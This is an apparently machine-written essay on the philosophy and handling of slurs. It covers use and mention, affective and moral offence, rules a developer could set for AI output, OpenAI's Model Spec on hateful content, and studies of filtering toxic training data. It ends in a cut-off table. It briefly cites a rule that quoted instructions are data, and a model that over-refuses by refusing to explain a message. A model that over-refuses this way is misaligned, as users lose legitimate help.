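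Even if quoted slurs often offend, they may not derogate. Hom pointed out in 2008 that people who aren't racist feel squeamish about almost any occurrence of a slur, and even about innocent words that resemble one, so their squeamishness doesn't reliably show that someone has demeaned a group. A dictionary that explains a slur may upset readers, but it does not normally demean the people the slur targets. Accounts based on meaning should predict this if a slur's meaning is supposed to explain derogation.

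The third step is the weakest. A word's meaning can affect people even when it isn't part of what a sentence says. "'Chernobyl' has nine letters" is about spelling, but most readers will think of the nuclear disaster. Defenders of meaning-based accounts argue that a quoted slur can similarly upset readers by reminding them of the contempt it normally conveys. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* considers this reply incomplete. A slur's meaning comes to mind whether someone uses or quotes the word, so a theory must also identify what ordinary use has that quotation lacks. The article's answer is the speaker's intention to refer to people with the slur.

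Jeshion objects to the third step for a different reason. She argues that Stojnić and Lepore assume, without defending it, that a single mechanism must explain every way in which slurs offend. Her own theory combines several. Expressed contempt explains derogation, while a slur in any position can remind hearers of stereotypes, add to the effects of past oppression or break a taboo. Evidence from quotation alone can't confirm or refute such a theory. But the theory needs some limit on adding mechanisms, as Jeshion acknowledges, because a theorist who adds a new one for every awkward case can explain anything.

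Hom, too, needs more than meaning to explain the offense. His point about sorting people into categories covers "Hermione is not a mudblood", but not "'Mudblood' has eight letters", which categorizes no one. For such cases he describes what he calls linguistic ventriloquism, in which people say a slur in a way they can defend as innocent while hoping its insulting meaning gets through. Some do this to denigrate their listeners, and others for the thrill of breaking a taboo. Because bigotry is common, Hom argues, listeners can't easily rule out such a motive when an outsider says the word.

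Suspicion that the speaker enjoys saying a slur could explain why people take offense at a lecturer who repeats it more often and more loudly than the lesson requires. It explains offense at a dictionary entry less well, since few readers suspect a lexicographer of enjoying the word. If the entry still upsets them, there must be another cause.

The argument from quotation therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion. It shows that a slur's contribution to what a sentence says can't explain all the offence that slurs cause. But a slur's meaning might still offend readers by coming to mind, and the argument doesn't show where derogation comes from.

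### Feeling hurt and being wronged

*How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* argues that the debate has treated two kinds of offence as one. Affective offence is an emotional and bodily reaction, such as the rise in heart rate and blood pressure that taboo words can cause in a hearer. Moral offence is a justified response to someone's wrongdoing. People often experience both at once, but either can occur alone.

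In 1961, civil rights activists deliberately exposed themselves to the first kind while training for the Freedom Rides, bus journeys that tested new desegregation laws in the American South. At training run by the organisation CORE, people called the volunteers slurs and subjected them to mild physical abuse so that the volunteers could practise staying non-violent. The words could cause real distress, but according to the article, the trainers did nothing wrong. Conversely, someone who has only just learned that a word is a slur may understand that a speaker has wronged somebody with it before the word has any emotional effect on them.

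Whether moral offence is justified depends on the kind of quotation. "'[Slur]' has six letters" can cause affective offence, but it normally gives no reason for moral offence because it doesn't report anyone being called the slur. "He said, 'Typical [slur], late again'" reports a colleague calling someone the slur, so moral offence is justified, but only at the colleague.

This explains whom to blame, but not why people mind seeing the word. "He called her a racial slur" reports the same wrong, and gives the same reason for moral offence, without printing the word. The extra effect of quoting it in full must be emotional, at least when the person quoting it has done nothing wrong.

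Sometimes a person does wrong by quoting a slur. The article describes a teacher who repeats a slur to students without finding out anything about them, and the word has badly harmed these students. The teacher doesn't disparage them but shows too little concern for them, so they can justly take moral offence.

The teacher example also weakens one of the article's objections to prohibitionism. The article compares breaking the ban on a slur to a serious breach of etiquette, which may cause shock or disgust but gives no reason for moral offence. However, if the ban exists to spare people pain, breaking it carelessly resembles what the teacher does. Prohibitionism can explain that kind of moral offence, though not the kind people feel when someone uses a slur to demean them.

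### Innocent words that sound like slurs

In 1999 a white aide to the mayor of Washington, D.C., described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that sounds like the n-word but has a different origin. A Black colleague complained. In 2020 a communications professor at the University of Southern California was explaining that languages have different filler words, like "um" in English. He pronounced the Mandarin one, which also sounds like the n-word, and a group of students said it had caused them pain.

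Stojnić and Lepore think these cases defeat every earlier theory. Neither speaker used or mentioned a slur, so neither conveyed an insulting meaning or uttered a banned word. They also argue that confusion between the two words doesn't explain the offense, because the professor had announced which Mandarin word he was about to say.

In their book *Inflammatory Language*, they develop an alternative, the articulation account. An articulation is a word's sound or written form. Certain articulations have acquired a shifting group of painful associations through history, culture and personal experience, and anything with the same sound or spelling can trigger them. The Mandarin filler word therefore triggers these associations when spoken in front of English speakers, but not when written in Chinese characters.

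The account also explains why one form of a word can be more offensive than another. Some Chinese names for minority peoples had several written forms with the same pronunciation, and readers took offence only at the form containing a component that means "beast". Stojnić and Lepore argue that the choice of character shouldn't matter if the word or its meaning caused the offence. They explain the censoring asterisk the same way. "Mudbl**d" is the same word as "mudblood", but the altered spelling has weaker associations.

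Conversely, they expect a slur to lose its power to hurt if the speaker mispronounces it so badly that it is hard to recognise. They compare this to a punch that misses, where the intended victim may resent the attempt but doesn't feel the blow.

Antony thinks this overlooks what listeners know. A sound has no painful history of its own, so people react because they recognise the word, perhaps so quickly that they don't notice doing it. She also thinks Hermione might be just as upset to hear "Draco called you a you-know-what," although nobody has pronounced the slur. Someone who learns that a garbled noise was meant as a slur could be as offended as if the speaker had said it clearly.

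Antony's best illustration is a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A New York police officer objected to his pipe, saying that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone. "Who do you think you are, Kant?" Morgenbesser replied. The officer heard a vulgar insult and took him to the precinct. The police released him only after a colleague came and explained Kant's moral philosophy. Antony argues that the officer's reaction depended on which word he thought he had heard, since the sound was the same either way.

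The Mandarin lecture is harder for her to explain, because the professor had told the students in advance which word he would say. She could reply that they recognised the slur automatically, before they had time to apply what they knew. That is plausible, but it brings her account close to Stojnić and Lepore's, since a familiar sound would then trigger the reaction whatever the listener believed. The Chinese characters are also a problem for her account, unless each written form can have its own history.

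Hom argues that similar sounds are neither sufficient nor necessary for offence. "Sink" and "ink" resemble a slur for Chinese people but aren't offensive. Some racists have used "Monday" as a code word for Black people, and although it sounds nothing like the n-word, it conveys the same contempt to those who know the code. Hom also objects that the articulation account doesn't distinguish slurs from other words with unpleasant associations, such as "bald", which may suggest ageing and lost attractiveness. Stone, in *Articulations and associations*, is more sympathetic to the account and agrees that articulations matter to the social power of language.

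Jeshion questions whether sound-alike words should matter so much. She says that outrage over them is extremely rare for slurs other than the n-word. Stojnić and Lepore give a few other cases, such as an Australian doughnut advertisement that used doughnuts for the letter "o" in "congratulations", so that part of the word looked like a racial slur. The company withdrew it and apologised. But a handful of public incidents can't show how common the reaction is. Jeshion argues that anything closely resembling a harmful act may upset people, and that this hardly calls for a new theory of slurs.

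Her case of the man who doesn't know the slur is a more serious problem for the articulation account. The sound has no associations for him, yet the speaker has demeaned him. Associations can explain why slurs hurt people who recognise them, but derogation also depends on what the speaker is doing.

### A slur alone in quotation marks

A slur that stands alone in quotation marks, like a dictionary headword, is the hardest case for a theory that explains offense by meaning.

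| Account | Why the quoted slur may offend | What should reduce the offence |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting meaning (Hom) | Readers suspect that the writer wants the insult to get through | An obviously serious purpose |
| Expressed contempt (Jeshion) | It recalls stereotypes and past oppression, or breaks a taboo | Whatever weakens those effects |
| Signalled perspective (Camp) | Readers find it hard to keep out the way of thinking that the word evokes | A context that rejects the slur |
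| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | Any occurrence breaks the ban | A substitute such as "the n-word", or an accepted exception |
| Tone (Lepore and Stone) | It evokes harmful images, feelings or memories | No general answer, since slurs and readers differ |
| History of the word (Antony) | Readers recognise a word with an oppressive past | A clear sign that the writer is quoting, with an explanation |
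| Articulation (Stojnić and Lepore) | Its spelling or sound triggers painful associations | A changed spelling, such as one with asterisks |

A partly hidden slur would help to test the last two rows. Readers still recognize a familiar slur when asterisks replace two of its letters, so the asterisks should help only a little if recognition causes the offense, and more if the written form does. The test would have to use a well-known slur in the same sentence, so that only the spelling differed between readers. Even then, a smaller reaction to the asterisks could mean that readers appreciated the writer's care.

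Context also affects how people react to a quoted slur. Antony imagines a prosecutor who has to prove that an attack was a hate crime. The prosecutor apologises to the court, explains why the exact words matter and then quotes the attacker's slur. Antony expects that members of the targeted group would still find it painful, but not in the same way as a hateful use.

A speaker can demean someone with a slur even inside quotation marks. Suppose someone walks up to a stranger and, in a mocking voice, explains where a slur for the stranger's ethnic group comes from. The speaker only mentions the slur, and the explanation may be accurate, but the choice of listener and tone demeans the stranger, and would do so even if the speaker replaced the slur with a polite abbreviation.

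## When mentioning a slur is acceptable, and what rule a model could follow

A law teacher who discusses a harassment case, or a historian who quotes an old newspaper, has to decide whether to repeat a slur in the source. Neither wants to insult anyone, but people disagree about whether that makes mentioning the slur acceptable.

### The defence of mention, and two doubts about it

In *Philosophical Reflections on “the Filthiest, Dirtiest, Nastiest Word in the English Language”*, Burgess-Jackson (2022) defends scholars and teachers who talk about the n-word. The word raises many questions, such as where it came from, how its meaning changed, who may use it and whether American law protects those who do. He gives counterexamples to two extreme positions, that saying the word is always wrong and that it is never wrong. He then uses further counterexamples to reject three principles that might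 separate right utterances from wrong ones.

His alternative follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that no formula ranks them when they conflict. Under such an approach, a lecturer has to weigh what saying the word would achieve against whom it would hurt, and the answer may differ from one class to the next.

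Burgess-Jackson never prints the slur. He thinks a scholar does nothing wrong by mentioning it, so he regards avoiding it as more than duty requires. He writes "joker" instead because readers who are upset or angry stop following the argument, though he first warns them that the substitute will still make them think of the real word.

A post on the law blog Balkinization, *N-Word Issues Revisited, and the "Use-Mention" Distinction Questioned* (2021), discusses an article by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin about similar controversies, some of them in law schools. Dworkin sets out an argument for not restricting mentions, even if they hurt people. The argument is that harm alone can't justify a restriction, because every question about regulating speech concerns speech that does some harm.

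The post's author once thought the most important first step was to separate use from mention, but came to doubt it. Using a slur does what the author calls semantic harm, which depends on the word's meaning. The sound alone can do "phonic" harm, as when listeners react to the old word for "stingy" that resembles the n-word. A lecturer who mentions a slur aloud makes the same sound as someone who uses it, so the mention can do phonic harm too. If phonic harm is about as bad as semantic harm, a dean can't decide how to respond just from knowing that the lecturer only mentioned the word.

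The author has no measurements of either harm and only suspects that the two arise through different mechanisms in the brain. Someone who uses a slur aloud also causes both harms, so a use should still be worse than a mention. The author accepts that this might justify restricting only uses, but concludes that the use-mention distinction must be supplemented with an account of why semantic harm is worse.

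DiFranco and Morgan (2022) argue in *No Harm, Still Foul* that slurring is wrong even when it harms nobody, which is a different reason for treating uses as worse than mentions. They imagine two bigots who use a slur in private conversation, and another who mutters it when alone. All three are already as prejudiced as they can be, so the word has no effect. If only effects mattered, these bigots would do nothing wrong, but a mildly prejudiced person who muttered the same slur would, because it might make that person more prejudiced. DiFranco and Morgan find this conclusion absurd.

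Someone who judges slurs by their effects could say that the bigots break a rule that is useful when everyone follows it. DiFranco and Morgan reply that a rule allowing slurs only where they do no harm might be even more useful. They imagine an island to which all racists have been banished. Letting the islanders tell racist jokes would amuse them and hurt no one, but the jokes still seem wrong.

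Their own explanation is that expressing a morally defective attitude is itself wrong. To express contempt, a person must both show it and endorse it. A therapy patient who admits "I hate gay people" as something to work on shows hatred without endorsing it. By the same test, a lecturer who quotes a slur to explain it does not normally express contempt, and so does not commit that wrong, even if hearing the word hurts a student.

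DiFranco and Morgan also shift the burden of proof to the speaker, who has to show that no contempt was involved, so targets don't have to prove that a slur harmed them. A lecturer who quotes the word once can show this more easily than one who keeps repeating it.

The account depends on the premise that an attitude can be wrong without having bad effects. DiFranco and Morgan defend this premise by appealing to a duty to be open to other people's good qualities and not to be hostile without good reason. Someone who thinks only consequences matter can reject this duty, but must then accept that the solitary bigot does nothing wrong.

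### When an abbreviation does the same work

A lecturer who says "the n-word" identifies the slur without saying it. In his article, Burgess-Jackson quotes the Connecticut Supreme Court's account of David Liebenguth, a white motorist who became angry with a Black parking officer over a ticket in 2014, and replaces the slur with "jokers" in brackets. Readers can still tell what the officer heard, and that Liebenguth later drove past him and repeated it more loudly.

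The substitute works because these readers already know the word. Someone who doesn't know it can't tell what "the n-word" stands for, and is more likely to need to ask. Many rare slurs have no agreed abbreviation, and some abbreviations are ambiguous. In South Africa "the K-word" refers to a slur for Black people, while an American might take it to mean an antisemitic one. An abbreviation also fails when the exact form matters, for example to someone searching court records, compiling a word list for a filter or asking how two spellings of a slur differ.

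Often an assistant can more simply refer to the slur as "that word". A user who asks about "Typical [slur], late again" has already typed it, so the assistant doesn't have to print it. Wilson's labellers made the same substitution to detect mentions. When the substitution works, it also shows that the answer doesn't need the slur, as long as the reader can tell which word is meant. If the user asks which slur a certain judge quoted, "that word" doesn't identify it, so the assistant has to describe, abbreviate or print the slur.

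### Whether a model can use a word at all

Suppose an assistant ends an answer about cooking with "But what would a [slur] know about food?" A person who wrote that would be using the slur. On Saka's account, using the slur requires intending to refer to people with it, so the assistant could be using it only if the assistant has intentions.

Many people would say that a model has no contempt to express. On this view, the model only calculates which tokens are likely to come next, and its slur is like one a parrot has picked up. DiFranco and Morgan's account seems to support this, because the kind of expression they judge morally is something a person does intentionally. They distinguish it from two weaker kinds. Behaviour can express the state that caused it, as a Freudian slip does, and a sentence can express a thought through the conventional meaning of its words. A model's sentence can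 express contempt in this last sense, whatever is going on inside the model.

If a model has no intentions, however, it can't mention words either, because Saka and Wilson define mentioning by what the speaker is trying to do. An assistant that defined a slur and one that insulted a user with it would both be neither using nor mentioning the word, so a developer couldn't use this distinction to permit one and forbid the other. A defender of this view could answer that an output should count as a use if a person writing the same text in the same situation would be using the word. This test lets a developer write a rule without deciding whether models have intentions.

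Others might say that the model speaks for somebody else. A company is responsible for its recorded announcements, and someone who asks an assistant for an insult and sends it to a neighbour has used the words in it. The assistant is then more like a ghostwriter. But this view doesn't explain the slur in the cooking answer, because the user didn't ask for it and the developer presumably trained the model not to write it. The developer may still be at fault for carelessness, like the teacher who repeats a slur without finding out who is in the class.

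An output may also count as slurring because its audience takes it as an insult. DiFranco and Morgan define slurring as any act that a member of the targeted group could reasonably interpret as disparaging them for belonging to it. They borrow the idea from legal thinking about sexual harassment. Some scholars in that field ask how a reasonable person with the victim's identity would see the behaviour, since others may miss what is demeaning about it. Under this definition, mocking an accent can count as slurring even if no slur is used.

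When applied to a model, this definition depends on what a reader could reasonably think rather than on what happens inside the machine, and that depends partly on what the reader knows. Users who know that no person wrote the cooking answer might reasonably conclude that nobody has disparaged them, but a neighbour who finds the same sentence in an unsigned letter has no reason to think so. DiFranco and Morgan also limit their moral judgment to intentional acts, so their definition alone wouldn't make the model blameworthy.

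The different acts involved in an insult may also require different things of a speaker. Following the philosopher John Searle's classification of speech acts, Burgess-Jackson lists five things Liebenguth may have done with his words: assert that the officer was Black and contemptible, try to provoke or intimidate him, vow to get even, express anger and contempt, and use his social position as a white man to degrade him. A chatbot that printed the same words would have no such social position, and it usually couldn't carry out a vow. It could still provoke someone, because that depends on how the person reacts.

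Expressing contempt is the hardest of the five to judge. In Searle's scheme, people who apologise are sincere only if they feel regret, but an insincere apology is still an apology. By the same reasoning, a model without contempt could still insult someone, though insincerely. This reasoning applies only if the model counts as a speaker.

How much it matters whether a model is a speaker, or speaks for someone, depends on why slurs are bad. It matters a great deal for theories that explain slurs by the contempt a speaker expresses (Jeshion) or the perspective a speaker signals (Camp). If the model is not a speaker and speaks for nobody, its slur might hurt without derogating. Jeshion describes the reverse case, in which a slur derogates a man but doesn't hurt him because he doesn't know the word. For Hom, the insult is part of the word's public meaning, so the sentence conveys the same falsehood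 whoever or whatever produces it. The question matters least for prohibitionists, who explain the offence by the word's occurrence, and for Stojnić and Lepore, who explain it by the word's sound and spelling.

### Three rules and seven requests

A developer has to choose a rule before philosophers settle these questions. The rules below treat a model's output as if a person had written it in the same situation.

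The *string rule* is never to output a word on a list of slurs, for any reason. Its most direct support is prohibitionism, the view that any occurrence of a slur breaks the ban on it. The articulation account supports a modified version that permits altered spellings but also calls for caution with innocent words that look or sound like slurs. Ordinary software can enforce the string rule by comparing the output with the list.

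The *use rule* allows a model to mention a slur but never to use it to talk about people, even to deny that it fits them. Accounts like Hom's and Jeshion's support this rule, because a writer who only quotes a slur doesn't normally apply its insulting meaning to anyone or express contempt.

The *derogation rule* is never to demean a person or group, with or without a slur. DiFranco and Morgan's account fits it best, because they locate the wrong in the attitude expressed rather than in the word. Jeshion's distinction between derogation and offence also supports it.

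The table shows whether each rule would let a model do as a user asks.

| Request | String rule | Use rule | Derogation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a slur the user typed | Yes, without repeating it | Yes | Yes |
| Say which slur a court judgment quotes | Only by abbreviation or description | Yes | Yes |
| Translate a threat the user received | Only with the slur masked or described | Yes, as a quotation | Yes |
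| Justify the removal of a hateful comment | Yes, without quoting the slur | Yes | Yes |
| Write a bigoted character's dialogue | Only without listed words | Depends on whether a character's use counts | Yes, unless the story is a pretext for abuse |
| Repeat a user's reclaimed self-description | No | Only as a quotation | Yes, if the friendly sense is clear |
| Insult a neighbour's religion without slurs | Yes | Yes | No |

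The string rule works worst when the exact word matters. A user who wants to show the police a translated threat needs to know how abusive the original was, and leaving the slur out of the translation hides that. The rule does little harm to definitions and moderation decisions, since "You called another member a slur for Roma people" explains a removal well enough.

The use rule is unclear about fiction, such as when an actor shouts a slur on stage. A developer who wanted the rule to cover novels would have to decide whether a slur in fiction counts as a use. The use rule also permits mockingly explaining a slur to a stranger whom the slur targets, which the derogation rule forbids.

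The insult to the neighbour shows why the derogation rule needs limits. If the user wants a joke about the neighbour's drumming at midnight, a strict reading would forbid it because it belittles a person, but most people would probably allow it between friends. A developer could restrict the rule to contempt for groups, or let people ask for jokes at their own expense.

The derogation rule gives the most sensible answers in the table but requires the most judgment. For example, the same translation of a threat helps both a frightened recipient and a user who wants to frighten somebody. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article about the company's rules for its models, points out that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the conversation. It rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer, so it can misjudge the context, a mistake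 that a string rule avoids only because it ignores context.

Both the use rule and the derogation rule allow careless mentions, such as repeating a slur six times in an answer when "that word" would do. If Antony is right that recognising a slur is painful, or if its sound alone can hurt, the derogation rule needs an added instruction to print a slur only when the task requires it.

### What OpenAI's written policy requires

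The October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has different rules for slurs, insults and swearing. The strictest bans hateful content that targets protected groups, including slurs, insults and any demeaning language. This is a root rule, so neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override it. The model may still refer to hateful content or depict it for critical, analytical or educational purposes, provided it doesn't endorse the content.

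OpenAI's rule most closely resembles a derogation rule that covers only protected groups. In two of its examples, neither of which contains a slur, the model should not list reasons for putting Christians in camps and should leave "no white people" out of an advertisement for a flatmate.

A weaker rule covers abuse of individuals, and users can override it by asking explicitly. When a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, OpenAI wants the model to make fun of the professor's height and hair, and treats a refusal as a mistake. The model should not help a user taunt a schoolmate for being gay. Under these rules, a model could joke about the neighbour's drumming but not the neighbour's religion.

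The guideline against swearing is even weaker. When a user asks for rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line, the model should write them.

OpenAI also wrote a rule that the model should translate, summarise, classify or correct text the user supplies, even if the output would normally break the rules on sensitive content. The reasoning is that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk, and that content moderators and other users have good reasons to ask. The model must not add disallowed material. If a user says they plan to send a translated threat to somebody, a separate rule against helping with illicit behaviour applies.

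The exception covers only text that the user pastes in. If a user pastes in a court judgment, the model can translate or classify the slurs in it. But if the user gives only the case's title, the model can retrieve the slurs only under the allowance for educational contexts.

An example about extremist propaganda shows that OpenAI wanted more than the use rule requires. A user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. In the acceptable answer, the model quotes a sentence, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. In the unacceptable answer, the model quotes the same sentence and adds only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s. Both answers mention the sentence without using it, but the second does not criticise it.

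The model also has to distinguish use from mention when it reads instructions. By default, OpenAI's models are not supposed to follow instructions that appear in quoted text. If a user pastes an email containing the words "delete all the files" and asks for a summary, the model should treat those words as part of the email, not as a command.

The 2025 wording is less clear about some harder requests in the table. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore makes an exception for artistic contexts, but its rule on hateful content lists only critical, analytical and educational ones. A novelist who wants dialogue for a bigot therefore has to argue that the scene is critical. The hateful content rule also has no exception for reclaimed slurs. Its examples don't include a user who asks what a slur means, though the educational exception would cover that question.

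OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that dealt largely with teenage users, and they announce no change to the rule on hateful content. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values. These values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, include harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent.

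Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, which suggests that OpenAI still comes closest to the derogation rule. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

OpenAI may have dropped its guideline on swearing, which was one of its style rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of those rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also added a default of following relevant social norms. In a newsroom or classroom where nobody says a slur even in quotation, this default could push the model towards the string rule.

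OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. It usually writes the rules to describe how it expects its models to behave within about three months, and training can lag behind. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations. For example, a model trained not to demean people might learn only to avoid certain words. It would pass a test by refusing to write racist jokes, but it would also refuse to tell the user what the colleague's message meant.

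## What removing offensive text from training data does to understanding

Developers can also delete offensive text from the training data before training begins. A model whose training data never included a slur is unlikely to write it, but it also has little information for working out what "Typical [slur], late again" means when a user asks.

### Filtering by word list

The best-documented word-list filter is the one used for C4, a collection of English web pages that Colin Raffel and colleagues built from an April 2019 copy of the web. They dropped every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggested completions, includes slurs but also the word "sex".

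Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited the result in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The list reduced C4 from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, deleting about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the surviving ones, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

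Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics, including debates about same-sex marriage. The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English, compared with 6% of the pages in white-aligned English.

Removing pages that mention a slur in order to explain it does the most damage to a model's understanding of slurs. In effect, a word list applies the string rule to training data, removing a dictionary entry, a court judgment and a racist rant alike if they contain the same listed word.

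Dodge and colleagues advised against word lists, but some developers still use them. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones whose developers used one to remove profane text. Checking only a page's web address takes less computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocked 4.6 million domains and scored other addresses by the listed words they contained, weighted by severity. This method keeps a newspaper article that quotes a slur, provided the filter doesn't flag its address.

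### Filtering by classifier

A developer who uses a classifier gives each page a toxicity score and deletes the highest-scoring pages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model of the same name, describes training a classifier for each of nine languages. The developers counted an example in the classifiers' training data as toxic if it scored above zero on any of five scales, such as religious bias or violence and abuse. They then deleted the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted toxicity.

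A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it removes 5% of the documents regardless of how much abuse a language's web pages contain. The developers also exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, which they considered filtered already. One of those collections, with 4.8 trillion tokens, was the main English source in the first stage of training.

Plenty of offensive vocabulary therefore remained. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion tokens of Apertus's training data and searched for the words on the list used to filter C4. About 660 million English documents contained at least one. The three most common were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", and the researchers argue that deleting such general words everywhere would severely damage a model.

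Classifiers make mistakes too. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from the web, then asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of them. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence about how badly audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. The percentage probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. All four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that a newer moderation model classified as toxic or demeaning.

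Outsiders often can't tell what a company filtered. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, don't describe any filtering for harmful content. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers filtered out content that was "not safe for work", but doesn't define the term. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple filters that remove only a small amount of harmful text.

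### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how filtering affects a model by pretraining 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and varying the training text. They trained several on a version of C4 that kept pages with listed words. For others, they removed those pages or pages above a chosen Perspective score. They also tried an inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic pages.

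To test recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then had it classify new ones. To test production, they had the models continue prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. The table shows percentage changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Filter | Data kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
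| Inverse filter | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Delete scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Delete scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Delete scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Delete scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4's word list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Moderate filtering looks like a good tradeoff here. A threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. The word list reduced recognition as much but reduced toxic output less.

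However, the filter mainly hurt recognition of the harder cases, which the average doesn't show. At the strictest threshold, the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool hate speech detectors, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

Having less text to learn from may explain part of the loss, but it can't easily explain all of it, because a filter for writing quality that deleted 54% of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%. Training every model on examples labelled for toxicity just before its test may also have hidden some of the damage. The figures for production have a different weakness because Perspective both selected the pages to delete and scored the output, so the filter removed exactly the kind of text that the test penalised.

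### Entanglement in two dimensions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering might also make a model's remaining toxicity harder to suppress later. They explained this in terms of the geometry of activations.

A list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A feature of the text, such as toxicity, can correspond to a direction in that space. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one feature also changes others.

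Imagine a model with only two dimensions and three features: toxicity, cookery and sport. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j

Here vᵢ is the arrow for feature i, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the arrows for features i and j. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so arrows pointing in opposite directions also count as fully entangled.

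If the three arrows are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If cookery and sport are instead only 20 degrees apart, and toxicity is at right angles to the line midway between them, toxicity is 80 degrees from one and 100 degrees from the other. Its entanglement drops to 0.17, while theirs rises to 0.94.

Pushing the activations away from toxicity can make the output less toxic. A push of one unit also shifts them by half a unit along the cookery and sport directions in the evenly spaced arrangement, but by only 0.17 units in the other. Li and colleagues expected a model that had rarely read toxic text to entangle toxicity with other concepts, so that suppressing it would disturb unrelated abilities.

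Li and colleagues tested the idea on a toy model with 4 dimensions and 12 features, each a sequence of symbols. For N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). This minimum is 0.5 for the three arrows and 0.43 for the toy model. They made some sequences rarer than the rest. As they added more examples of the rare sequences, the entanglement of those sequences fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. However, the symbols have no meaning, and they did not calculate entanglement for the language models in their main experiment.

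### Adding 4chan to clean text

For that experiment they trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of clean text from C4, then varied how much they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the training text, and the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

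The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it answered yes-or-no questions about whether ToxiGen statements were toxic. Its general knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would score 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text.

Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They used 8,960 ToxiGen statements, holding out a fifth for testing. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, the probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference is small, but more heads had very accurate probes, and those heads are the useful ones for suppressing toxicity.

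In another test, the researchers listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained only on C4 and 11 for the one also trained on 4chan text. The second list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jews", which is just the name of a group. A probe may therefore work partly by detecting mentions of groups that 4chan users attack, regardless of what the text says about them.

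The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Their main method, steering, shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried an instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each model continued 3,000 ToxiGen prompts, and Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. To check whether these methods harmed general ability, the researchers measured average loss per token on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

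| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
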